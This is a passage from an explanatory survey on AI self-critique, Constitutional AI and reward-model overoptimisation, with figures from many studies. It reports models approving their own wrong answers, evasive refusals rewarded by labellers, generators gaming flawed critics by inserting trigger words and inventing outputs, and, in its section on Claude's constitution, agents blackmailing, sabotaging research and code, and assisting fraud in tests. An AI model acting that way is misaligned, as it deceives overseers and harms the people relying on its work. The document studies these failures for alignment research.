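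Self-preference is a related idea, but it concerns style rather than authorship. A model assigns higher probability to text that resembles its own writing. If it also rates text higher for being predictable, it will favour its own drafts and any others in a similar style. To isolate this effect, researchers would need to compare answers of equal quality in different styles, which none of the experiments in this section did.

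Lu and colleagues (2025), cited by Zhou and colleagues, found that checking is particularly effective when the critic comes from a different model family. Self-preference could explain this result, but so could the fact that a critic from another family has different gaps in its knowledge. Different models can still share errors.

### Agreement as the easiest reply

A model can write "no contradictions found" about almost any draft, but to object usefully it has to name a particular fault. *ReFlect* (Fan Huang, 2026) tested whether a checklist would make models check their work more carefully. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B worked on six kinds of task, including contest maths, financial questions and household planning. After every three steps, they had to stop and review their assumptions, consistency and direction.

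Huang audited 100 of Qwen's reviews and found that 90 consisted of stock phrases reporting no problem. The models got nearly all the financial questions wrong, yet the reviews changed the answer in only one of Qwen's 60 runs and none of Llama's 60. That change replaced one wrong answer with another. The checklist also used up space, and a quarter of Llama's runs reached the length limit before they finished.

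RealCritic reports a similar sign of empty approval. Qwen2.5-72B answered 46.2% of a set of college maths problems correctly, and the figure was the same after it reviewed and corrected its own answers.

GPT-4 rejected almost every valid colouring, though, so models don't always default to approval. A model that can't tell whether an answer is right may give whichever verdict the task and prompt make most natural, which is often approval in an ordinary review of its own work.

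Huang also reports that false approvals stayed between 76% and 98% across nine ways of checking the same two models' answers to 300 problems. These included reviewing the answer in writing, running code, checking the format, and asking a different model, GPT-4o mini. The figures are hard to interpret because the paper describes them in two ways. Its summary presents them as the share of wrong answers that the critic approved (the false acceptance rate), but its appendix defines them as the share of all problems on which the critic approved a wrong answer. Under the appendix's definition, 98% would mean that almost every answer was wrong, yet the models' average scores were around 20%.

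If the figures are instead the share of approved answers that were wrong, a critic that approved answers at random would score about 80%. The paper also counts answers that earned partial credit as wrong, and even a method that could see the correct answer scored 87%. The range is therefore weak evidence of how lenient the critics were. The audited reviews are better evidence, although they come from a single model.

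### Why plausible mistakes are harder to catch

The tournament answer was hard to reject because its parts agreed with one another. A critic can spot a contradiction by comparing two parts of a text, but a solution that reasons correctly from one false assumption has no contradiction to find. The critic has to question the assumption, which may take the same insight that the author lacked.

Stronger models tend to make more of these consistent mistakes. This helps explain why Zhou and colleagues' critics caught a much smaller share of wrong answers as the generator grew stronger, but approved correct answers only slightly more often. The tests contained similar numbers of correct and incorrect answers wherever possible, so the decline doesn't simply reflect the strong generator making fewer mistakes.

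A stronger critic doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues found cases where GPT-4o, used as a critic, improved results no more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and both helped only a little. These cases involved strong generators, or problems that were very easy or very hard. Weak generators benefited more from review. With GPT-4o as the critic, the accuracy gap between Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B shrank by 76%.

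When a model reviews its own work, upgrading it makes it a better critic but also makes its mistakes subtler. A team therefore can't assume that a better model will catch more of its own errors.

### When self-checking breaks correct answers

Samanta and colleagues also tested loops in which the model decided for itself whether its answer was wrong. In some, it judged each answer nine times, and the system revised the answer if any, most or all of the verdicts were negative, depending on the version. The table shows averages across rounds, with broken answers as a percentage of initially correct answers and repaired answers as a percentage of initially wrong ones.

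| Rule for revising an answer | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers left alone | Correct answers broken | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single negative verdict | 68.3% | 66.9% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Any of nine negative | 94.6% | 30.9% | 21.4% | 8.1% |
| Most of nine negative | 70.2% | 69.9% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| All nine negative | 34.7% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

The last two columns have different bases, so a larger percentage doesn't necessarily mean more answers. With a single verdict, the loop breaks more answers than it repairs if over 36% of first answers are correct. In these experiments, about 52% were correct, so out of 100 problems the loop would break about six correct answers and repair about three wrong ones. At that starting accuracy, the other three rules also break more answers than they repair.

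Asking the model nine times mostly made it stricter or more lenient. *J* was 0.35 for a single verdict and 0.40 for a majority of nine, and it was lower for the other two rules.

Most of the damage occurred when the model never approved a final answer. When it eventually approved one, the loop had broken only 2.5% of the correct first answers in that group. The figure was 77% when the model ran out of rounds, and 51% when it declared the answer wrong but could find no faulty step.

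Samanta and colleagues therefore changed the system to return the first answer whenever the loop ended without an approval. With this safeguard, self-correction produced a net gain in nearly every round. The change protects good answers from wrong rejections, but it doesn't catch mistakes that the model approves on the first pass.

### Self-checking by reasoning models

Some evidence suggests that models trained to reason at length before answering are better at checking their own work. In RealCritic, five conventional models lost between 1.8 and 5.1 points on average when they reviewed their own answers, while OpenAI's o1-mini gained 3.3.

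That average includes large gains and losses. o1-mini's score rose by 24 points on college maths but fell by 28 on a set of multiple-choice science questions. Only 20% of its first answers to the college problems were correct, half the rate of the weakest conventional model. Reviewing them raised its score to 44%, about the level of the other models' first answers. Some of the gain may therefore have come from fixing unusually poor first answers, perhaps including badly formatted ones.

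One of the models Samanta and colleagues tested was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Its first answers were 72% correct on average across six benchmarks. Self-checking lowered this to 68%, and adding the safeguard raised it to 75%. On AIME, a difficult maths competition, the three figures were 65%, 46% and 67%. The system limited each step to 500 tokens (short pieces of text), so the model couldn't reason at its usual length.

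Zhou and colleagues found that both reasoning and conventional models recognised fewer correct answers as problems became harder, although longer reasoning helped. All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so their error rates are a poor guide to how often current models approve their own mistakes.

### What separates the loops that work

Self-correction works best when something outside the model exposes the mistake, or when the mistake is easy to see in the output, like the missing words in Self-Refine's sentence-writing task.

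In Stechly and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose in all four tasks when a program did the checking. Much of the benefit came from having more attempts and a reliable way to recognise a correct one. When GPT-4 answered afresh up to 15 times without feedback, it solved 28% of the Game of 24 problems and 68% of the Blocksworld problems. When the program reported that its previous answer was wrong, it solved 36% and 60%. More detailed feedback made little difference in three of the tasks, but in Blocksworld, pointing out the first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87%.

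A successful revision doesn't prove that the critique was right, either. In a second run on the tournament problem, the model wrote its solution in separate steps and again reached 276, but this time it flagged the answer as wrong. It said its first equation was wrong because it had confused games won with games played, but these are the same number because every game has one winner. The new solution used the same equation but happened to try three left-handed players before eight, and so reached the correct answer of 36.

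In Ishay and Lee's logic-programming loop, revision with a solver's feedback raised average accuracy from 54.6% to 78.0%. The results show which mistakes outside evidence can expose. On three sets of puzzles, revision cut the number of programs that failed to compile from 360 to 18 across the four reasoning models. But the number that ran and gave a wrong answer rose from 117 to 127, partly because fixing the syntax let flawed programs run for the first time.

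The solver detects syntax errors but not valid programs that misstate the puzzle, so the model was still the only critic for that kind of mistake. DeepSeek V3 approved only 667 of 1,000 results, of which 249 were wrong, and left the other 333 visibly unfinished. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved nearly all of its results and was rarely wrong, but when it did fail, it had approved the result at least four fifths of the time.

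## Constitutional self-critique: one model as author, critic and labeller

In Constitutional AI, a language model criticises, rewrites and ranks answers according to written principles, and a new model learns from the results. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022) to train a harmless assistant without asking people which answers were harmful. If the critic misses a mistake, the new model can learn to repeat it.

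### From draft to training example

The first stage uses a model trained on human feedback to be helpful but not trained to avoid harm. It receives a prompt written to provoke a harmful answer. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.

The system then picks one of 16 principles at random. Each principle pairs a request to criticise the answer with a request to rewrite it. In the wifi example, the model's criticism is that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and its new answer advises against hacking.

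The model critiques and revises its answer to each prompt four times, using a new random principle each time. With 182,831 prompts, that makes about 731,000 revisions. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, plus ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

Nothing in this stage can reject a revision. The critique contains comments but no decision to accept or reject, and every revision is eligible for the training set. A later round may repair a bad revision, but the bad version stays in the data as an example to imitate.

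### From preference labels to reward

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model reads both, along with one of 16 further principles, and chooses the less harmful answer. The training data records the probability the feedback model assigned to each answer, so an uncertain judgment counts for less.

These comparisons, mixed with 135,296 human judgments of helpfulness, train a preference model that can score any answer. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce answers with high scores.

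The feedback model is usually a pretrained model from the same series as the assistant, although Bai and colleagues describe it as independent. In one variant, the feedback model reasons in writing before it chooses, and it is the helpful model, the same kind that wrote and criticised the first drafts. Written reasoning made its labels overconfident, with probabilities close to 0 or 100%, and the assistant learned to give more extreme answers. Restricting every label to between 40% and 60% improved the assistant's behaviour. This limits the influence of any single label, but the effects of thousands of labels with the same bias can still add up.

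| Step | Who judges | What could catch a mistake at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Critique and revision | The model that wrote the draft | A later round, though the faulty version stays in the data |
| Fine-tuning | Nobody | Nothing |
| Preference labels | The feedback model | Labels made under other principles may outweigh it |
| Reinforcement learning | The preference model | Human helpfulness labels, if the mistake also makes answers less helpful |
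| Tests after training | Crowdworkers | Their own judgment of the finished model |

The crowdworkers chatted with pairs of models and chose the better answer each time. They rated the constitutional models as more harmless than models trained on human judgments of harm. The comparison probably favoured the constitutional models, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers when they labelled the older training data but were instructed in the new test to prefer answers that engaged with the question.

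### How a misread principle spreads

In one published example, a critique misreads the answer. A user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the model's first answer gives practical tips. The first revision removes them, advises against theft and suggests food banks. The second critique calls this answer perfect. The third says the assistant should point out that theft is illegal, although the answer already did.

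The fourth critique is that talk of illegality "may be too intense for young children", though nobody had mentioned children. The model was probably responding to a principle about whether an answer contains anything inappropriate for children, and it wrote as if they were the audience. The wording is part of the cause, since the matching revision request is for an answer more suitable for children. The fourth revision drops any mention of the law and says only that stealing is wrong and can hurt people.

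Bai and colleagues don't discuss this answer further, but their method would use the principle about children in about one in 16 rounds, or roughly 46,000 revisions. If the model often misread the principle in the same way, the fine-tuned assistant would learn to talk to some adults as if they were children.

One principle in the second set favours the more "age-appropriate" and "family-friendly" answer, and it would apply to about 11,000 comparisons. A feedback model with the same misunderstanding would choose the vaguer answer in many of them. The preference model would learn that leaving out legal consequences makes an answer more harmless, and reinforcement learning would reward the assistant for leaving them out.

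The other principles would weaken the effect. Crowdworkers might also find the vague answers less helpful, but they could not trace the problem to a misread sentence about children.

### Whether the critique does the work

Bai and colleagues tested whether the model needed to criticise its answer before revising it, by comparing revisions made with and without a written critique. A preference model trained on human judgments of harm scored the revisions. Critiques improved the revisions of smaller models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The researchers also read critiques by their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, and found that many were inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the first answers.

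For a large model, then, most of the improvement seems to come from the instruction to rewrite. This makes sense because the revision request repeats the standard by telling the model to remove harmful content, whether or not the model has first described it. *Reward Engine* (2026) makes a similar point about Self-Refine and Reflexion, citing Stechly and colleagues.

Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. But if a model revises well after an inaccurate critique, the critique explains the revision poorly. The researchers also suggested that critiques could help uncover subtler harms, which an average score might not reveal.

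More rounds of revision raised the harmlessness score each time but lowered the helpfulness score. Inspection showed that the first revision removed most of the harmful content and later ones changed little. The researchers warn that preference-model scores become less reliable at the high end, so the later gains may be smaller than they look. Some of the gain might come from vaguer answers, since human labellers at the time tended to reward evasiveness.

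Using more principles had no significant effect on the harmlessness score, although it made the revisions more varied.

### A replication with a small model

In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated the method with Llama 3-8B, which has less than a sixth as many parameters as the original model. Zhang fine-tuned it on about 10,000 self-revised conversations, then on 5,000 preference labels from GPT-4o, so the small model criticised its own work only in the first stage. Zhang also replaced the separate preference model with direct preference optimisation, which trains the assistant directly on the comparisons.

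The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, a relative drop of about 40%. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, the average score fell by 9.8%, from 6.05 to 5.46. Most of the loss came in the second turn of each conversation, where the score fell from 5.28 to 4.28.

The finished model also showed signs of collapse. In one case it ended an answer by repeatedly thanking the user and wishing them a great day. Zhang traced the problem to the first stage, where many of the final revisions contained repeated emojis. The principles concern harm, so a revision full of harmless emojis could satisfy all of them and still be a bad example. Even an accurate critic would have missed the problem if it was asked to look only for harm.

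Zhang concludes that self-improvement emerges only in larger models. The experiment is weak evidence for this because it tested only one model. Filtering out the emojis might have prevented the collapse.

The labelling stage had a different weakness. One prompt asked about history's most effective bank robbers. The first answer declined, saying the question would take an immense amount of research, while the second warned that robbery is a serious crime and should not be celebrated. GPT-4o was asked to compare them for toxicity, racism, sexism and social bias, and it chose the first. That answer contains nothing toxic, but its excuse is implausible, and training on this label would reward the model for making it.

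### Critiques of critiques

A critique may be wrong, and one remedy is to have a model criticise it. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether judging a critique is easier than writing one, and whether this stays true at each further level. A first-level critic reads a question and two answers, then gives its own answer with reasons. A second-level critic also reads two of those critiques, and a third-level critic reads two second-level critiques as well.

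The method worked for people. Among 32 university graduates, accuracy on 64 high-school maths questions rose from 66% for first answers to 83% for critiques, 91% for second-level critiques and 94% for third-level critiques. A majority vote among five first answers, which took about as much effort as reaching the second level, was 82% accurate.

Across the models they tested, Wen and colleagues found that critiques at any level struggled to beat the first answers. They then looked more closely at two models, using questions that each model answered correctly in some, but fewer than 70%, of its attempts. Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on maths problems rose from 31.7% to 34.6% with one critique and to 35.9% at the third level. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, its accuracy rose from 26% to 40% with one critique but no further at higher levels. Some of the gain from the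 first critique may be due to chance, because the researchers chose questions on which the first answers had done badly.

The next table shows how often the critic's own answer was correct, depending on whether the two inputs it read were right.

| Inputs | Gemma 2 9B, first level | Gemma 2 9B, third level | Qwen2.5 14B, first level | Qwen2.5 14B, third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 64.3% | 92.8% | 98.4% | 98.9% |
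| One correct | 42.3% | 51.1% | 55.5% | 52.3% |
| Both wrong | 13.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 1.3% |

When the inputs disagreed, both models found the correct answer only about half the time. When both inputs were wrong, the critic almost never found it, and Gemma did worse at the third level than at the first. Questions with two wrong inputs are probably harder, which explains some of the failure. But a pipeline with three levels of review would record these answers as having passed all three.

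People who reviewed the models' work did better. On difficult maths questions, people who read two of Qwen2.5 7B's answers before giving their own were right 53% of the time, compared with 46% for the model and 44% for people working alone. Their lead over the model was only four or five questions out of 64, but people who read the larger Qwen2.5 72B's answers had a similar lead.

### Kimi K2's self-updating critic

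Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, learned partly from its own judgments on tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing. The model wrote several answers and compared them in pairs against a set of rubrics. Some rubrics covered general qualities such as clarity and relevance. Others, meant to stop the model from gaming the comparisons, forbade answers that opened by complimenting the user or explained why they were good answers.

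Moonshot addressed one weakness of a fixed critic by updating K2's critic throughout training, using K2's latest attempts at tasks with checkable results, such as maths problems and code that a program could test. The critic therefore learned from outside evidence about the kind of work the generator was producing at the time. We can't tell from K2's overall scores whether better judgment of maths also makes a model a better judge of essays, because those scores reflect many other parts of its training.

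Moonshot also warns that the rubrics may favour answers that sound confident. The rubrics discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single clear recommendation, so K2 may overstate its certainty on ambiguous questions. The critic could therefore apply the rubrics correctly and still reward the wrong behaviour.

Models had an even larger role in producing K2's training data for tool use. They generated more than 20,000 tools, wrote tasks with rubrics and simulated the users, while a simulator supplied the tools' responses. A judge model then kept only the attempts that met the rubrics. For coding tasks, Moonshot added real environments, where running the code could expose mistakes that a simulation would miss.

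### Training on Claude's constitution

Anthropic's early constitutions were lists of separate principles. The one it published in January 2026 explains the reasons for its principles, because Anthropic expects a model to apply a rule better in unfamiliar situations if it understands the rule's purpose. The model that imagined a child asking about shoplifting might have done better if it had known why the principle mentioned children.

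Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations and rank possible answers, which can then train later versions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) also lists several Claude models among its authors. A Claude model can therefore contribute to the standard, write answers under it and judge those answers.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this kind of training works, using fictional scenarios that tempt an AI agent to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them. The researchers first had Claude generate thousands of similar scenarios, and a model acting as judge kept only the responses that resisted temptation. Training on about 10,000 of these responses reduced misbehaviour only to 15%.

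Filtering with Anthropic's preference model was even less effective. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the preference model, like Claude, was bad at judging how an agent should behave in these situations.

Changing what the responses contained gave better results. When instructions encouraged Claude to reason openly about its values, the trained model misbehaved in about 3% of scenarios, and in about 1% with nearly three times as much data. Another data set, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, matched this with far less text. To build it, Claude wrote each prompt, reviewed and improved it, drafted a response, and rewrote the response after reading it alongside the relevant part of the constitution. Without that rewrite, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of scenarios.

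The last step was therefore essential, but it combined reviewing with rewriting, so, like the 2022 experiments, it doesn't show that Claude needed to find fault with a response to improve it.

The two kinds of training data differed more clearly on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios that resembled the test barely improved the audit results, while the advice data improved them more. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations very different from the test, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

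In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests cover only some situations, and that these methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit a badly designed reward. Later tests have found other kinds of failure. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

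### A written standard and its reader

A written constitution makes a model's training goals much easier to inspect and change. Nobody can read tens of thousands of human preference labels and summarise what they train a model to do. When crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers, correcting that preference would have meant collecting new labels. When the constitutional models became preachy, Bai and colleagues could rewrite the principles and have a model label the answers again. A model can also apply the constitution to far more examples than people could, without people having to read harmful material.

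A written standard, however many principles it contains, doesn't provide an independent check on how it is interpreted. In the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss the analogy between Claude's constitution and constitutional law. In law, a court can rule that an official has misread the text. In constitutional training, the same model or a close relative may write the answer, criticise it and label it. If all three roles share a misreading, the critique and the label will support the answer, and nothing in the training records will look wrong.

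This matters less when the model has the knowledge to behave better than it does. The helpful model in 2022 could explain why hacking a neighbour's wifi was wrong, even though it had just recommended an app for it. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in more than a fifth of the test scenarios, yet it could write good advice for a user facing a dilemma. Self-critique can improve behaviour only by drawing on knowledge the model already has.

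The critic's approval also can't establish which of these situations applies. Models had reviewed both the test-like scenarios and the advice data before Kutasov and colleagues trained on them, but only the separate audits showed that one set worked much better than the other.

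## How training amplifies a critic's errors

A critic that filters a fixed set of outputs can only be wrong about those outputs. When its verdict is the reward in reinforcement learning, the outputs change, because training makes whatever the critic approves more common, including the outputs it approves by mistake. Quality can then stall or fall while the critic's score keeps rising, which is known as overoptimisation. In the extreme case, called critic capture, the generator has adapted so closely to the critic that its approval no longer indicates quality.

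### The rise and fall of true quality

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a model can optimise against a critic before quality falls. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model (a critic that gives each answer a numerical score) instead. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained much smaller reward models on those labels. They used one of the smaller models as the critic and the gold model's score as the measure of true quality.

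The generator optimised against the critic in two ways. In best-of-*n* selection, it wrote *n* answers and kept the one the critic scored highest. Reinforcement learning used the critic's scores to update the generator.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which is how far a new model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. It is calculated by dividing the probability of each answer the new model gives by that answer's probability under the starting model, then averaging the logarithms of these ratios. It is 0 if nothing has changed, and 3 if a typical answer has become about 20 times as likely. For best-of-*n*, it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 when *n* is 1,000.

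With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-*n* selection: true quality = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: true quality = *d*(α − β log *d*)

True quality starts at zero for the original model. The constant α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β reflects how strongly the critic's errors then reduce it. Both depend on the critic and the method.

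The slope of the first curve is α − 2β*d*, so quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β). Beyond the peak, further selection raises the critic's score but makes the answers worse. At twice that distance, the answers are no better than the starting model's, and beyond it they are worse. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, quality peaks at *d* = 2, which means picking the best of about 150 answers. Losing the whole gain would take about 24 million answers, far more than ordinary selection would use.

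Reinforcement learning can move further from the starting model because each update starts from the previous one. In these experiments, *d* grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. The second curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Distances for the two methods aren't comparable, because reinforcement learning moves much further to reach the same score.

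Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-*n* curve using results for *n* up to 1,000, and the curve then predicted the results up to 60,000. But it describes averages, and single questions can look different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the critic's top choice among 10 answers was "A sponge". Its top choice among 100 was a description of a tornado, which raised the critic's score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. Its top choice among 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge.

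Gao and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that choosing the highest-scoring answer selects partly for quality and partly for errors in the answer's favour, so true quality rises more slowly than the score. The second is that optimisation produces answers unlike those the critic learned from, which it scores less reliably. The second probably causes the fall in quality, because simple random errors of the first kind can't. Dorner and colleagues' proof that extra attempts never reduce accuracy assumes a critic without the second problem.

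Larger critics had a smaller β, so quality held up better. A larger generator gained less from optimisation, but its true quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model, a common safeguard, had about the same effect on true quality as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. The problem also occurs without a separate critic. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, such as the one in Zhang's replication of Constitutional AI.

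More training data for the critic helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyses an idealised case in which a critic learns from *M* comparisons and the generator may move up to a KL divergence of *K*. The best possible gain grows with the square root of *K* or of log *M*, whichever is smaller. *K* should therefore grow roughly in line with log *M*, because a smaller *K* wastes some of the data and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

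Aouad and colleagues varied *M* from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters. The square root of log *M* fitted peak quality closely, although log *M* itself fitted about as well for the smallest critic. The square root of log *M* rises by only 40% over that 500-fold increase in data.

Both experiments used another model as the standard of truth, so neither covers cases where people themselves prefer a worse answer. The generators in 2022 were also too weak to manipulate a critic deliberately, and Gao and colleagues expected that their curves might no longer hold once models could.

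### One approval in a group of eight

Many developers now train reasoning models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The generator writes several answers to the same question, and the critic gives each one a reward. To compute each answer's advantage, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

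Suppose a model writes eight answers to a hard problem, all of them wrong, and the critic approves one. The approved answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the approved answer has an advantage of 0.875/0.33, or 2.65, and the other seven each have an advantage of −0.38. Training therefore makes the approved wrong answer more likely and the other seven less likely. It would also make a correct answer less likely if the critic rejected it.

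| Answers approved out of 8 | Advantage of each approved answer | Advantage of each rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none rejected |

An approved answer's advantage is the square root of the ratio of rejected to approved answers. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that this value does not depend on the answer's content or the model's confidence. A wrongly approved answer therefore gets the same advantage as a correctly approved one, and that advantage is largest on hard problems, where approvals are rare.

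As training makes the approved answer more likely, similar answers appear more often in later groups and receive more approvals. Each approval gives a smaller advantage as approvals become common, but more answers are approved. The process stops when the critic approves all eight answers in a group. The average reward is then at its maximum and every advantage is zero, so the reward can no longer correct the mistake.

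### Why random errors mostly slow learning

A single wrong approval doesn't necessarily start this process. If the critic's errors are random, it may approve one wrong answer and later reject a similar one, so the effects tend to cancel out.

Suppose that a share *p* of answers is correct and that the critic's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. Correct answers earn an average reward of *s* and wrong ones earn *f*, so the overall average is *f* + *pJ*, where *J* = *s* − *f* is the critic's discrimination. After subtracting this average, correct answers have a mean reward of (1 − *p*)*J* and wrong answers have −*pJ*. With a perfect critic, these values would be 1 − *p* and −*p*. Random errors therefore multiply the learning signal by *J* without changing its direction. A critic with *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.20 keeps three quarters of the signal. Dividing by the standard deviation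 of the rewards adds another factor, so *J* is only an approximate guide to the speed of learning.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Rate or Fate?* what this implies over a whole training run. If *J* is above zero, the model should eventually learn as much as it would from a perfect critic, but it takes longer, with roughly twice as many steps when *J* is 0.5. At zero the model drifts, and below zero it gets steadily worse. When they trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to write Python and flipped some of the rewards, its accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of *J*, as predicted.

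Real training runs, however, have a limited number of steps. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the same set of experiments, the model reached 20.8% accuracy with correct rewards. With *J* at 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6% when most were wrong approvals. In another study, a larger Qwen model still reached 72% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 76% when none were. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% were reversed, which the theory doesn't predict.

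The theory also assumes that errors are independent, which *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, it found a correlation of 0.53 between a critic's failures on eight answers to the same question, though the question's difficulty may explain part of this. Correlation isn't always harmful, since a critic that wrongly rejects all eight answers produces no learning signal.

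### Errors the generator can learn to trigger

The calculation with *J* no longer holds when an error depends on something the generator controls, such as a word or a format. If the critic approves every answer that contains a certain word, the generator can learn to use that word. The false acceptance rate may then rise from near zero at the start, when the word is rare, to near 100% later.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues studied this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can check exactly. They added errors to the program's verdicts and trained two models for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. Before training, both models got about a fifth of the answers right. The table shows their accuracy on new sums after training.

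| Error added to the critic | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Approves half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Approves answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Approves any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
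| Approves any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The critic did far less harm when it approved a random half of all wrong answers than when it approved the wrong answers that contained one particular word. Consistently rejecting correct answers in a particular format did little harm because the models learned to avoid that format. In an extreme version, the critic rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo kept using English but added repetitive words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language. Both models still improved at arithmetic.

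When the critic approved near misses, the models soon produced almost nothing but near misses. By about step 50, the critic was approving almost every answer, so training had almost no signal left and accuracy stopped rising.

The two trigger words had different effects because the models behaved differently after writing them. A model that learned to begin with "Certainly" usually went on to do the sum properly, but one that learned to write "python" produced code it couldn't run and then invented the output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of the correct 79.637.

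Egashira and colleagues used the true rewards to measure whether answers containing a pattern were better or worse than average at the start of training. They called this the pattern's conditional advantage and tested it with dozens of three-word phrases as triggers. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. "Reason step by" appeared in 13% of the initial answers, and rewarding it produced a model that endlessly repeated its instructions. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but appeared in only 6% of the initial answers. The phrase faded during training, and the model reached 89% accuracy. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually spread while accuracy plateaued.

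A critic's initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. When Egashira and colleagues had the critic approve near misses on only one side of the true value, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but the trained models were worse. Some errors did no harm because the model never produced the outputs that triggered them. For example, a Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python", so it trained almost as if the critic were perfect.

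Making the critic's error less consistent also helped. When the critic approved "python" answers only half the time, the models didn't exploit the error. This is probably because an invented answer then earns about 0.5 on average, which is less than an honest attempt earns once the model gets most sums right. When the critic approved them 80% of the time, the models learned much more slowly but didn't collapse completely.

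Egashira and colleagues found the same three outcomes in a model with 32 billion parameters. But they designed the errors themselves and used a task simple enough for a program to check. Real critics may have several flaws that interact. Even brief access to the exact checker changed some of the results.

### Evidence from 58 studies

Gupta and Joshi applied Egashira and colleagues' distinction between random and systematic errors to 58 studies. They conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning, while wrong approvals that a generator can trigger lead to plateaus or collapse, including in experiments with unmodified language-model judges.

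Some errors are systematic but tied to particular questions, so the generator can't spread them to other questions. The lenient software tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, for example, inflated the training reward by about 8 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems. In another study, replacing 10% of the correct reference answers with the model's own mistakes lowered average accuracy by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8 points.

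This helps explain why one paper found an imperfect critic good enough while another found noisy data destructive. The first tested random errors, and the second used wrong answers the model already tended to give.

The evidence is narrow, though. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Most tasks were mathematical, and few models had more than 32 billion parameters. Some important results come from a single training run, or from one generator paired with one critic. None of the studies trained agents on long tasks.

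The reliance on Qwen matters because these models can improve even when rewards carry no information. With random rewards, *J* is zero and the model should learn nothing, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21 points on MATH-500, compared with 29 from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause. Qwen may have seen the test problems before, or the training algorithm may have reinforced useful habits it already had.

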